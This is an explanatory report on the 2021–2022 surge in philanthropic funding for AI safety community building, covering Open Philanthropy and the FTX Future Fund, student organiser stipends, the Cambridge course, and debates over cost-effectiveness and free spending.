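# Returns on the 2021–2022 surge in funding for AI safety community building

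## What was funded, and what would count as a return

AI safety is technical and policy work aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In 2021 and 2022, the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund spent heavily on bringing new people into the field. They paid for student groups and their organisers, retreats, and introductory courses. People at the time mostly called this community building, though funders now call it capacity building. In November 2022 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the Future Fund, collapsed. The fund closed, and much of the spending ended or passed to other organisations.

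Whether this money was well spent depends on how many people work in AI safety because of it, how much each of them cost, and whether research grants would have achieved more with the same sum.

The programmes very probably changed many careers. Asya Bergal, who makes capacity-building grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reports that in 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of these, 60% named something her team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. It is much less clear how many of them would have ended up in the same work anyway, and any estimate of the cost per researcher depends heavily on that number. Bergal thinks capacity building is badly underrated, but she writes that she has no rigorous method for comparing its value with that of direct research. Most of the other figures also come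 from funders and programmes with a stake in the result.

### The field around 2020

AI safety was a very small field when the funding surge began. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that Open Philanthropy funds, estimated in its 2022 profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI. Billions went to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. 80,000 Hours also estimated that around 300 people worked directly on the problem, about two thirds of them in technical research and the rest in strategy, policy and advocacy.

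80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives an earlier estimate of about 430 people working on AI. The author took the roughly 2,300 highly engaged members of effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with given resources, and multiplied by the share who said in a 2019 survey that they worked on AI. Funding for AI risk was put at about $40 million a year. The author called all these numbers extremely rough and had not checked them with the people involved. The 300 and the 430 also measure different things, since the 430 relies on survey respondents' own descriptions of their work and leaves out anyone outside the movement. Both estimates put the field at a few hundred people. By 2025 it had over a thousand, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*.

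Those few hundred people worked at a handful of places, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. On the policy side, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in Washington in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy over five years. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists that grant among the year's main events.

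Most newcomers came through effective altruism or the online communities around it. Many also accepted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of this community, opens with an imagined but typical case. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machine intelligence), follows the debates on web forums, and chooses a career accordingly. The surge in funding paid for more of these campus groups and more activities for their members.

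Leaders of the effective altruism movement already wanted AI safety to grow before the funding surge. Participants at a 2020 leaders' meeting thought that AI should ideally get 28% of the movement's money and labour, while 80,000 Hours guessed that it was getting 13%. The participants also wanted the share for the movement's own growth and research into priorities to rise from an estimated 17% to 23%. Staff from longtermist organisations were heavily represented, which may have tilted the result.

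### Who paid

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. It began funding AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The spending on recruitment came from a small team under Claire Zabel, who took over the area in early 2019 and still had only three colleagues in early 2022. Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget funded this team along with others that had a different job. Zabel wrote that her team tried to increase the number of people who could make progress on longtermist problems, rather than make progress on them directly. The team's yearly commitments grew from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021.

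Zabel's predecessor, Nick Beckstead, went on to run the FTX Future Fund. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX, who had set out as a young man to get rich so that he could give his earnings away. When the fund launched publicly in February 2022, it planned to distribute at least $100 million within the year and thought it could in principle distribute $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI was one of its many interests, which also included pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself.

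The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was an intermediary between the large funders and the students, advising university groups and arranging pay for some of their organisers. According to CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%*, 13 of the 17 universities it focused on had funding for a part-time or full-time organiser in the 2021–2022 school year, up from 6 the year before. CEA later ended that programme. Its announcement, *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, referred organisers to two Open Philanthropy fellowships, one for people running student groups anywhere and one, worth over $100,000 a year, for especially promising people early in their careers.

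The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund was much smaller. It collects donations and makes grants to projects that supply other projects with talent, money or knowledge. EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* lists payouts of about $1.2 million for the second quarter of 2021 and $2.4 million for the first quarter of 2022.

It is hard to say how much these funders spent in total on AI safety recruitment, partly because some money may be counted twice. Open Philanthropy funded CEA and 80,000 Hours, and Zabel noted that a small part of her 2022 total would go to programmes that make their own grants and might report the same dollars again. Much of the money was also not designated for AI safety. Zabel's team recruited for longtermist work in general, and early in 2022 she listed recruitment aimed specifically at AI safety among the things it could fund much more heavily in future.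 The FTX Future Fund's June update (2022) classified $20 million of grants and investments as AI and $34 million as effective altruism. A student group in the second category might send one member into AI safety, another into biosecurity and a third into banking. Anyone estimating the cost per AI safety researcher has to decide how much of that group's budget to count.

### Meta work and direct work

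Effective altruists divide what they fund into direct work, which is the research or policy work itself, and meta work, which increases the number or skill of the people who do it. A paper on how to detect deception in a language model is direct work, and a reading group that leads a student to write such a paper ten years later is meta work. Three of the four funds at EA Funds support direct work on particular causes, and the fourth, the Infrastructure Fund (formerly the Meta Fund), supports work that could multiply the effect of the other three. EA Funds advises donors against giving to the Infrastructure Fund if they want their money to help others "with as little ambiguity as possible".

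The case for meta work is the multiplier argument. As Bergal puts it, someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for life has nearly doubled their own lifetime impact.

Direct and meta work overlap in practice. Zabel came to think that good direct work could recruit people as well as meta work does. One conceptual insight can open up several smaller research questions for others, and a new organisation creates jobs for people who could contribute but could not have founded it. An academic who spends most of the week on research may still train dozens of students. A comparison that doesn't credit research grants with the people they attract will therefore make recruitment look better than it is.

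### Measuring the return

The simplest measure of a programme is its conversion rate, the share of participants who go on to work in AI safety. This is fairly easy to find out, and it says nothing about cause, because some of those people were on their way already. The return depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme:

Added researchers = participants × (share entering the field with the programme − share entering without it)

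Cost per added researcher = cost of the programme ÷ added researchers

Suppose a hypothetical course has 100 participants and a budget of $600,000. Ten participants later work in AI safety, but four of them would have done so anyway. Organisers can see only that ten entered the field, which suggests a cost of $60,000 per researcher, but the course added six, at $100,000 each. The scale is realistic, as one FTX Future Fund grant provided up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer programme on machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students.

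Nobody can observe the 4%. If the true figure were 8%, the course would have added two people at $300,000 each, three times as much, and its alumni list would look the same. The best way to estimate the figure is to follow a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place or, better, applicants who lost out in a lottery. Asking participants what they would have done otherwise is cheaper but less reliable, and an evaluator with neither kind of evidence has to guess.

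80,000 Hours made such a guess for BlueDot Impact, which has run AI safety courses since 2021. BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them held full-time AI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours reasoned that if the courses made each of those people only around 10% likelier to join the field, BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. In terms of the formula, about 14% of participants entered the field, and the courses account for a little over one percentage point of that. The 10% is an unmeasured assumption, and using 5% or 30% instead would give about 50 or 300 careers. 80,000 Hours also puts the entire field at just "over a thousand" people in 2025, so either BlueDot has taught a very large part of it or the two counts define an AI safety job differently.

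Surveys of people already in the field trace careers back to their causes, so they cannot supply the numbers that the formula needs. They leave out anyone who took a course and then went into another field, such as banking. Eli Rose acknowledges in *Introduction & Takeaways*, his account of a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey, that the data were mostly success stories and captured very little about people who had started towards the field and turned away. A programme can also put people off. If it puts off more people than it attracts, the number of added researchers is negative, and a survey of researchers would not reveal this.

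Cost is easier to estimate, though it includes more than the grant. Organisers and grantmakers also spend time that they could have given to something else, and Zabel thought in 2022 that their time was scarcer than money. In its 2019 estimates, 80,000 Hours valued a year of a committed person's labour at $100,000, but said this could be wrong by a factor of ten. At that rate, two volunteers who each gave a year to the hypothetical course would raise its cost to $800,000 and the cost per added researcher to about $133,000. These figures exclude the cost of employing the researchers once they enter the field.

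Even a reliable price per added researcher would leave three unknowns.

The return depends partly on how good the researchers are. 80,000 Hours argues that the best people are considerably more productive than their peers, and that employers often see a wide gap between their first and second choice for a job. If that is right, most of a programme's value may come from one or two of its alumni. It is hard to tell from an average over a class of 100 whether it included those one or two people, or whether they needed the programme.

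The result also depends on when the evaluator checks. Bergal describes Marius Hobbhahn, who received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, began AI safety research on the side in 2022 and, after a training programme in 2023, founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. An evaluator who checked on him after three years would have found him still a student and missed his later work. The formula can also overcount, because some programmes mainly speed up people who would have entered the field anyway. A grantmaker whom Bergal quotes would probably have found a way into AI governance regardless, but credits a grant and a fellowship with making it happen much faster. The benefit in such a case is perhaps a couple of extra years of work, but the formula counts either a whole added researcher or none, depending on the date of the check.

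The last unknown is whether some recruits do harm. They may do the work badly or alienate people whom the field needs as allies. They may also advance the technology that worried them, as the imagined student in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* does by taking a job building large language models. 80,000 Hours considers bad outcomes of this kind significantly rarer than good ones, but acknowledges that some people think the field as a whole has done more harm than good so far. In the invented course, if one of the six added people does as much damage as another does good, the net gain is four researchers, at a cost of $150,000 each.

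## 2021 to mid-2022: how much was spent and why funders chose speed

Claire Zabel's movement-building team at Open Philanthropy committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. By 10 March 2022 it had already committed over $65 million for that year. Zabel gave these figures in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) and explained why she had decided to spend faster and evaluate less.

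### Spending up to mid-2022

The $60 million for 2021 is more than the roughly $50 million that 80,000 Hours estimates the whole world spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020. But Zabel's team recruited for every longtermist field, and she gave no separate figure for AI safety. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who then ran Open Philanthropy together, lists some of the main community-growth grants of 2021. The recipients include an academic institute that studies global priorities, two makers of online videos and CEA. Any of these might lead someone to AI safety, but none of them worked only on that.

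Movement building was also a fairly small part of Open Philanthropy's giving. The organization recommended over $400 million of grants in 2021, mostly for global health, so Zabel's team accounted for less than 15%. Karnofsky and Berger planned to roughly double the total in 2022 and triple it by 2025.

The FTX Future Fund grew much faster. By mid-June 2022, less than four months after its launch, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). The fund had no category for community building. Its $20 million for AI included research, such as $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematician and his students to work on alignment theory. Its $34 million for effective altruism included much besides recruitment.

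The grants that the fund described individually give a rough minimum:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | Conferences, student groups, online resources | about $14 million |
| Atlas Fellowship | Scholarships and a summer programme for high-school students | $5 million |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | The LessWrong forum, events, an office | $2 million |
| Non-trivial Pursuits | Career outreach to students | $1 million |
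| ML Safety Scholars | Summer programme on machine learning and AI safety | up to $0.5 million |

These add up to about $22 million. Only the last and smallest was specifically for AI safety. The fund also gave a few hundred thousand dollars in total to university students' summer projects, most of them in AI safety, through more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000. Adding the $65 million Zabel counted brings the two funders' commitments to community building to at least $87 million by the middle of 2022. The real figure must be higher, because Zabel's count stops in March.

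### Why Zabel put time before money

In her first years in the job, Zabel spent much of her time working out whether proposed grants cleared the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. By 2022 she spent less time on this and more on creating new things to fund, such as undergraduate scholarships and grants for academics to develop courses.

One reason was that she already knew many of the organisations she funded. She thought a fifth evaluation of the same organisation would probably teach a funder much less than the first. Open Philanthropy's research, including its 2020 survey, also suggested that these organisations were recruiting promising people at a reasonable rate. Enough people whose work her advisers rated highly said, some of them unprompted, that the funded projects had helped them get into that work.

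Meanwhile, the money available for longtermist work had risen enormously. A funder with more money can make grants further down its list, so its bar for funding falls. Zabel concluded that most of the grants her team was used to making would now clear the bar easily, so further scrutiny would rarely change a decision. Some weaker proposals that she would once have ignored might clear it too. The team lacked time to find and create opportunities, and the field lacked committed people to do the work.

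She therefore began to prioritise "time-effectiveness" over cost-effectiveness. For the new programmes in particular, her team focused more on how much good longtermist work would result from each hour of the team's time than from each dollar.

Zabel illustrated this by comparing her scholarships with career advice from 80,000 Hours. For each career changed, advice takes a moderate amount of money and a great deal of advisers' time, while scholarships take a lot of money, a moderate amount of grantmakers' time and no advisers' time. When a reader asked whether she would reject the scholarships on cost alone, she said she would still fund at least many of them, because 80,000 Hours could not absorb enough extra money to make them unnecessary.

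The choice between programmes can depend heavily on the value of an hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advising takes $20,000 and 100 hours of committed people's time per changed career, while scholarships take $60,000 and 20 hours. The scholarships cost $40,000 more and save 80 hours, so they are the better choice if an hour is worth more than $500. At about $50 an hour, the rate implied by 80,000 Hours' rough valuation of committed labour, advising is far cheaper. At $500 an hour, which 80,000 Hours did not rule out, the two programmes cost the same once time is included. Zabel wrote that ideally she would have a conversion rate between time and dollars that she trusted. Without one, she treated time-effectiveness as a rule of thumb.

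The claim that money was plentiful was well founded in 2022. An open call for outreach projects by Zabel's team drew 94 applications in about a year, of which around 24 had nothing to do with effective altruism or longtermism. That August, Rose (2022) reported in *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* that the team had funded 25 of the other 70, rejected 28 and referred 15 to smaller funds. The grants came to just over $5 million. Rose wrote that the number and quality of applications, rather than available funding, limited the programme. The rejections suggest that the team was still selective, even if it spent less time assessing applications.

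The evidence that past grants had worked was weaker, since it came largely from people who had made it into the field. It also concerned organisations Zabel had funded for years, while the extra money was partly for new programmes, which had no track record yet and which she expected to achieve less per dollar than many of the older ones.

Zabel regretted not moving sooner. She thought she should have hired more people, asked grantees for less information, and argued harder for promising projects when evidence was sparse. She also thought grantmakers spent too long on borderline cases. If a grant's expected value really is close to the bar, wrongly funding or rejecting it loses little.

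### Zabel's doubts and her test

Zabel also said that total spending was a poor guide to impact. She thought that, even among grants above the bar, the best tenth achieved at least ten times as much per dollar as the worst tenth.

A tenfold spread would normally be a strong reason to evaluate grants more carefully. It matters less to a funder who can afford every grant above the bar, because ranking them doesn't change which ones get money. But if the budget shrinks, the funder needs to know which grants are in the best tenth, and Zabel's team had been spending less time trying to identify them.

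She worried about measurability bias, the tendency to favour projects with impressive numbers, which large programmes and popular content produce easily. When she thought about it most carefully, though, she leaned slightly towards helping a few exceptionally promising people work through the questions holding them back. She expected the bias to get worse as the team grew, because she would have to rely more on metrics and less on her own knowledge of each project.

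Zabel worried about motivated reasoning mainly in her views on AI itself. Some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that advanced AI would very probably end in catastrophe and that most or all research agendas had little hope of preventing it. Large parts of this made sense to her, but it frightened her, and she noticed herself flinching away from it. She feared she was underestimating the chance of such a future because people in her position could do so little about it. If the pessimists were right, adding people to the existing research agendas would be worth much less.

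Zabel wasn't sure that the balance between recruitment and direct work was right either, because good direct work also attracts people. When a reader asked about funding programmes that train community builders, she supported such experiments but was "pretty unsure" whether the movement had already gone too far in that direction. She thought many community builders knew too little about the problems they were recruiting for, and that a clumsy explanation could put off the people they most wanted to recruit.

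New meta projects were starting much faster than a few years earlier, and Zabel wanted to see the community's growth pick up again in response. If there were no early signs of this within a year or two, she said, she would be "a lot more pessimistic about the value of much of our work".

Funders rarely commit to a test like this in public, but Zabel's was loose. She didn't say how much growth would be enough, or whether she would count members, job applicants or working researchers. Growth could also have come from rising public interest in AI. FTX's collapse eight months later damaged the movement's reputation and budget, so slow growth after that would not show that the grants had failed.

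### Fast grants at the Future Fund

The Future Fund had even more reason to hurry, because it was new and had a huge fortune to give away. In May 2022, Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours and worked on the fund's team, argued for faster spending in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He put Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion and expected nearly all of it to go to charity. Giving away just a 5% annual return on the money then available to the movement would take about $2 billion a year. If the fund gave $300 million in 2022, it would be $1.2 billion short of the yearly return on the assets of Bankman-Fried and his colleague Gary Wang.

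MacAskill was more sympathetic than most to saving money for later, but he thought giving should greatly increase. Philanthropy has diminishing returns, so it makes sense to spread giving over the years. He also thought it was worth building organisations that could absorb large sums, in case the movement later wanted to spend quickly. It also felt wrong to him to hold so much wealth while people were suffering.

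His other argument was that community building is an investment. He estimated that the movement had spent roughly $200 million and generated more than $30 billion for its causes, a return of 150 to 1. He thought the return looked very good even without FTX.

This is weak evidence for funding more student groups. The $30 billion was mostly wealth that donors still held, and much of it depended on the value of a cryptocurrency business. If it included all of Bankman-Fried's $24 billion, subtracting that would leave $6 billion and lower the ratio to about 30 to 1. That would still be an excellent financial return, but according to Zabel the field was short of people. The number of billionaires it had attracted doesn't help much in estimating how many researchers another student group would add.

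MacAskill also thought that, with so much money available, trying something was often better than studying it at length first. The Future Fund put this into practice by giving more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to award to projects they knew about. The fund's staff checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, although more than half of the regrantors had made none.

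Beckstead and colleagues were pleased with the results. They would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and they estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. The fund was assessing its own grants, at most a few months after making them, and planned to estimate their cost-effectiveness more thoroughly later in the year.

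The fund was less happy with its open call for applications. It received over 1,700 in three weeks and funded 69. The staff had hoped to attract company founders and others from outside the movement, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already in effective altruism or working on the fund's priorities. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for outsiders with full-time jobs to develop a proposal. That seems a fair point, but the call still did little to recruit new people quickly.

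Another reader, Parker Whitfill, suggested two ways to measure what the grants achieved. The fund could make some decisions at random, or it could score the applications and later compare projects just above the cut-off with those just below it. Either method would have provided the comparison group that evaluations of recruitment usually lack. But someone would have had to follow up with both funded and rejected applicants a few years later, and the fund closed in November.

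### Criticism of free spending

Some people in the movement found the new money disconcerting. *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, another post from early 2022, was written by someone who had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and found it surreal to consider applying for a salary five times as high.

Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, expressed this unease as two specific objections. He thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, but student groups were now paying for weekly restaurant dinners and all-expenses-paid retreats, and several people had asked him whether his transatlantic flights to a conference were a good use of charitable money. The doubters included committed members and a student who shared the movement's aims and might otherwise have been more involved. If such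 people stayed away, the spending was driving off some of the recruits it was meant to attract.

His other objection was that money distorts people's judgement. Joining the movement had once meant giving money away, but now a first-year student who started a longtermist group could get paid, fly to conferences and receive a generous budget. Rosenfeld doubted that such a student would look very hard for flaws in longtermism. He had met several organisers who weren't convinced by it but pursued it anyway for the money, and had heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, whether to pretend to be effective altruists for a free trip.

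This also makes it harder to judge whether the programmes worked. While the funding lasts, students who came for the money are hard to tell apart from those who came for the cause, so headcounts from 2022 could overstate how many people would stay.

Many of the replies disagreed with Rosenfeld about appearances. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said the movement's reluctance to spend had bothered him when he first joined, because it made people seem less serious about their stated goals. Ben West, who had hiring experience, heard more often from candidates who wondered why such important work didn't pay better than from those who thought it paid too much.

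Trevor Levin offered data from a retreat that Harvard's effective altruism group had run that spring. He had asked participants how uncomfortable the spending made them, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the 18 who answered gave an average of 3.1. The average was 8.3 for whether the retreat had made them want to be part of the community. One person answered 9 to both questions and may have read the discomfort scale backwards. Levin pointed out that everyone in his sample had accepted a free retreat. The survey therefore missed the people Rosenfeld was worried about, those whom the spending had put off beforehand.

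Other replies gave examples of the preference for saving time going wrong. Levin had seen people refuse to spend a few hours saving thousands of dollars because they considered time more valuable than money. Peter Wallich recalled an offer of about $140 of the movement's money for two long taxi rides to a meeting that turned out to be half an hour of set questions and worked fine over video. Adam Gleave mentioned retreats organised with less than two weeks' notice and no clear need to hurry. Late bookings cost more, but he thought the larger loss was that everyone had less time to prepare. If he was right, these retreats wasted the time of committed people, which was supposed to be the scarce resource.

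In an essay a month after Rosenfeld's, MacAskill agreed with much of this. He thought most of the cases people complained about were avoidable mistakes, and advised against luxury and flippant talk about money, especially on campuses. But he didn't want a return to the old frugality, which had put off many capable people. To protect independent thinking, he suggested people with unusual ideas should be able to apply to more funders, and gave the regrantors as an example. The regrantors did add more decision-makers, but all their money came from FTX.

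In mid-May, Stuart Buck replied to Rosenfeld that the movement might soon have the opposite problem, and wondered whether people should worry more about cutbacks. Over six months, shares in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, had fallen 82% and shares in Meta had fallen 43%. Bankman-Fried's net worth had halved in a month.

### The argument for paying organisers more

Open Philanthropy nevertheless went ahead with higher pay for student organisers. In August 2022 Bergal and Zabel explained the reasoning behind its two new fellowships. They had evaluated 78 people for the one that paid student organisers and offered funding to 47.

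Leaving aside possible harms, Zabel was pretty confident that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made the university five percentage points more likely to end up with a very strong group instead of a median one. A median group might have less than half as many strong members.

She gave no figure for the value of a very strong group, but her example implies a minimum:

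Extra value needed = extra pay ÷ increase in the chance of a very strong group

Assuming an organiser works 300 hours a year, the raise costs $4,500. Giving 100 such raises would cost $450,000 and produce five more very strong groups, or $90,000 for each, with no effect on the quality of the other 95. The argument works if a year of a very strong group is worth at least $90,000 more than a year of a median one.

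That figure is not outlandish. If a funder would pay $100,000 for an additional AI safety researcher, the stronger group needs to produce roughly one more each year. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Bergal said that most grants covered 15 hours a week or less. For an organiser who worked 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise would need to yield $135,000 of extra value to be justified. With three organisers working 300 hours each and the same five-point improvement across the group, the figure is $270,000. For one organiser working 300 hours, it is $450,000 if the raise improves the chances by only one point.

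The five points were an illustration, and Zabel had little evidence for the real number. She knew that some university groups had been much more successful than others, even among the top universities, and took this as a sign that organisers mattered. Differences between the students or luck could also explain some of the gap. For the claim that higher pay would attract good organisers, she had only anecdotes of promising people whom low pay had put off. Offering the two rates at random to similar groups would have tested this directly. Zabel wasn't sure that the effect would be large enough, but considered the raise "an experiment worth trying for a few years". Open Philanthropy later ended the stipends.

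Outsiders could not check whether a strong group was worth the money. Zabel said the internal cost-effectiveness estimates were difficult to share because they were rough and contained sensitive judgements, including about the value of different kinds of work.

She accepted that higher pay might look frivolous, but said Open Philanthropy preferred to explain its unconventional choices where it could rather than give up good ideas for fear of disapproval. She thought this had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most for the team's goals. She also expected good pay to seem more natural in an AI safety group, since people associate AI safety with the well-paid technology industry and such a group does not claim to have found the best possible use of money.

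Rosenfeld's worry about incentives was harder to answer. Zabel agreed that generous pay could attract people who did not share the team's goals, and that this was a particular problem in student organising, where results are hard to measure and her team had limited time for vetting. She hoped a larger team would catch most of the people who were pretending to share those goals. Bergal's published criteria for organisers started with being truth-seeking and open-minded, but she added caring about the group's aims only after a reader pointed out that it was missing.

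## What the money paid for: student groups, stipends, retreats and courses

Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship, which paid student organisers, was open to more kinds of group than the CEA programme it replaced. Bergal and Zabel would fund groups on AI safety, existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), rationality or forecasting as well as effective altruism. The money covered organisers' time and expenses such as food. Open Philanthropy left training and mentoring to other organisations.

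Bergal hoped organisers would build a small core of members who met for serious discussion, rather than spend most of their time attracting newcomers. She relaxed her standards somewhat for people who only handled logistics, and for organisers in remote places where a better one was unlikely to turn up soon.

By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended $5,873,322 in these grants. The recipients worked in more than 100 places, from Harvard and Oxford to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. Each place received an average of about $50,000 over roughly two years. Under terms Open Philanthropy published later, part-time undergraduates in the United States typically got $21 to $27 an hour. At those rates, $50,000 would pay two students for 15 hours a week over two academic years and leave a few thousand dollars for food and books.

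The Century Fellowship supported far fewer people but paid each of them far more. According to Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, fellows received at least $100,000 a year for two years, plus $10,000 a year for personal development and, if they lived in the United States, a health insurance stipend. Fellows who supported student groups automatically got another $100,000 a year for group expenses.

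The 2022 cohort had eight fellows. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, paid for one of them, and Open Philanthropy recommended $1,889,027 for the other seven, or about $270,000 each. Three of the eight worked mainly on AI risk itself, while the other five were mostly recruiting or planning to. One of those five was starting an organisation, AI Safety Hub, and another had run workshops and a $25,000 research contest.

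### How the older funders withdrew

CEA gave up its programme for top universities in 2022, partly because it could not keep up with demand for basic services, such as funding and advice calls, which more than tripled in a year. In roughly the second half of 2021, the team evaluated over 50 funding applications, handled 200 requests for calls and had 125 people at its retreats. It kept hiring just to provide what organisers already expected, which left little time to try anything new.

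CEA had also misjudged what organisers wanted. Group leaders had said they would need more management and job stability before they considered organising full-time, so CEA offered them a programme with weekly management calls. There was plenty of demand, but the remote calls were less useful than CEA had hoped. Some of CEA's own staff were more interested in other approaches, including recruiting directly for AI safety. CEA also worried that it was discouraging others from experimenting because it seemed to be in charge of the whole area.

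In January 2022, CEA asked full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the help they had received on a scale of 1 to 7. CEA's services averaged 4.2, and help from others averaged 5.1. The others included Zabel, the Infrastructure Fund's Buck Shlegeris, and the Global Challenges Project, which supports student organisers. CEA separately surveyed organisers of newer groups at top universities, whose ratings averaged 4.8 for CEA's services and 5.4 for help from others.

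CEA cautioned that its comparison divided its own help into 13 services and everyone else's into 8, which may have lowered its scores. It added that some of its retreats were meant for less experienced organisers than those who responded. The sample was also very small. CEA's scores added up to 246, which at an average of 4.2 means about 59 ratings, or fewer than five per service.

Even so, the ratings were relevant to CEA's decision about who should support organisers, but they are much less useful for estimating how many researchers the groups produced. An organiser might give a 7 to a call that saved an afternoon of paperwork, even if no student changed plans as a result. To estimate that number, CEA would have had to follow the students, ideally in groups with and without its help. CEA's estimate of its own effect, at least ten additional part-time organisers at top universities, also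 doesn't measure what happened to the students.

The EA Infrastructure Fund stopped taking applications from most university groups in August 2022 because its managers were short of time and thought student organisers had enough influence on the movement to deserve a funder who could think harder about strategy. They expected Open Philanthropy to be more selective, since it was accepting about 68% of applicants while the fund had accepted just under 85% of university groups. Bergal's count from earlier that month, 47 offers among 78 organisers, gives an acceptance rate of 60%.

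The managers acknowledged that Open Philanthropy would now make more of the decisions, so one misjudgement could affect many groups at once. Organisers would also lose the fund's monthly check-ins. The fund continued to support city and national groups, projects involving several universities, and organisations such as the Global Challenges Project.

### The Cambridge course

In 2020, the only regular activity for people in Cambridge interested in AI safety was a discussion group that read a paper or blog post at each meeting. Newcomers lacked the background and stopped coming, while people who knew the subject well learned little. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put together a curriculum. EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism organisation, tested it early in 2021 on ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world, who could then teach it.

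The main organiser expected about 50 applications for the next round, that summer, and got more than 250. EA Cambridge accepted 168 people and sorted them by technical background into online groups of about five. After an introduction to machine learning, each group met a facilitator for an hour and a half every week for seven weeks, with about two hours of reading before each meeting. The meetings and reading took roughly 25 hours in total, and participants could add a project of about ten hours. Around 120 people attended at least three quarters of the discussions.

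The course was cheap. EA Cambridge offered facilitators £800 each for the next round. At that rate, the summer's 28 facilitators would have cost £22,400, or about £130 per participant, excluding the organisers' time.

The feedback form asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before the course. On average they reported a 10% increase. EA Cambridge preferred this method to comparing the answers with application forms, because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest. But participants estimated the "before" figure from memory, and only 83 of the 168 had filled in the form.

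### The groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford

The Harvard AI Safety Team started in spring 2022, after students had spent a semester handing out books and holding reading groups and dinners about existential risk. One of its founders wrote individually to people who were already interested, and nearly all of them joined. The team soon had more than 15 active members, who met for dinner on Monday evenings and spent about half of each meeting silently reading research. Members had to be considering a career in the field. This made the group committed, but it also makes members' later careers weak evidence of the group's own effect.

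That autumn the students expanded into two organisations, one at Harvard and one at MIT. More than 230 people applied for an introductory programme based on the Cambridge course, and about 130 enrolled, forming 13 reading groups that met weekly. The organisers presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem. Nearly all the facilitators had done AI safety research, and most were doctoral students.

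About 60 of the 130 were still attending late in the term. Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment reported that more people had dropped out at MIT, where the programme started later and had no office. The groups also thought they had scheduled the best material too late. Many participants' favourite topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but the programme covered it only in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many people had left. The groups also paired 20 students with research mentors, but started so late in the term that most of the students did little research. The Harvard Crimson reported that by the following spring the Harvard group had 35 members from the two universities and roughly 50 other students in its programme.

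More than a dozen organisers worked over ten hours a week on the groups, several of them almost full-time. Twelve people working ten hours a week for 13 weeks comes to 1,560 hours, which would cost about $37,000 at $24 an hour, or $620 for each participant who stayed. The true cost must have been higher, because this leaves out the office, the food and two retreats. The groups later became more expensive. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records an October 2024 grant of $1.17 million for their running costs.

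Students at Stanford could join the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which covered AI and other risks. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes a $400,000 grant in June 2022 for SERI's summer fellowships, which matched students with mentors. Someone at Stanford replied to the autumn update from Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment and hoped to copy some of what had worked for those groups.

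### Retreats

In *University Groups Should Do More Retreats*, Trevor Levin (2022) argued that a weekend away could do more than a term of reading groups. He had met many people who agreed with the movement's ideas but changed their plans only after a retreat. He thought students treated reading groups like classes, where they discussed ideas without expecting to act on them. At a retreat, they had time to think about their own lives and talk to people who had already changed careers. Levin guessed, without much confidence, that 5 to 10% of attendees made a major change in their priorities, which would be two or three of the roughly 32 people at Harvard's spring retreat.

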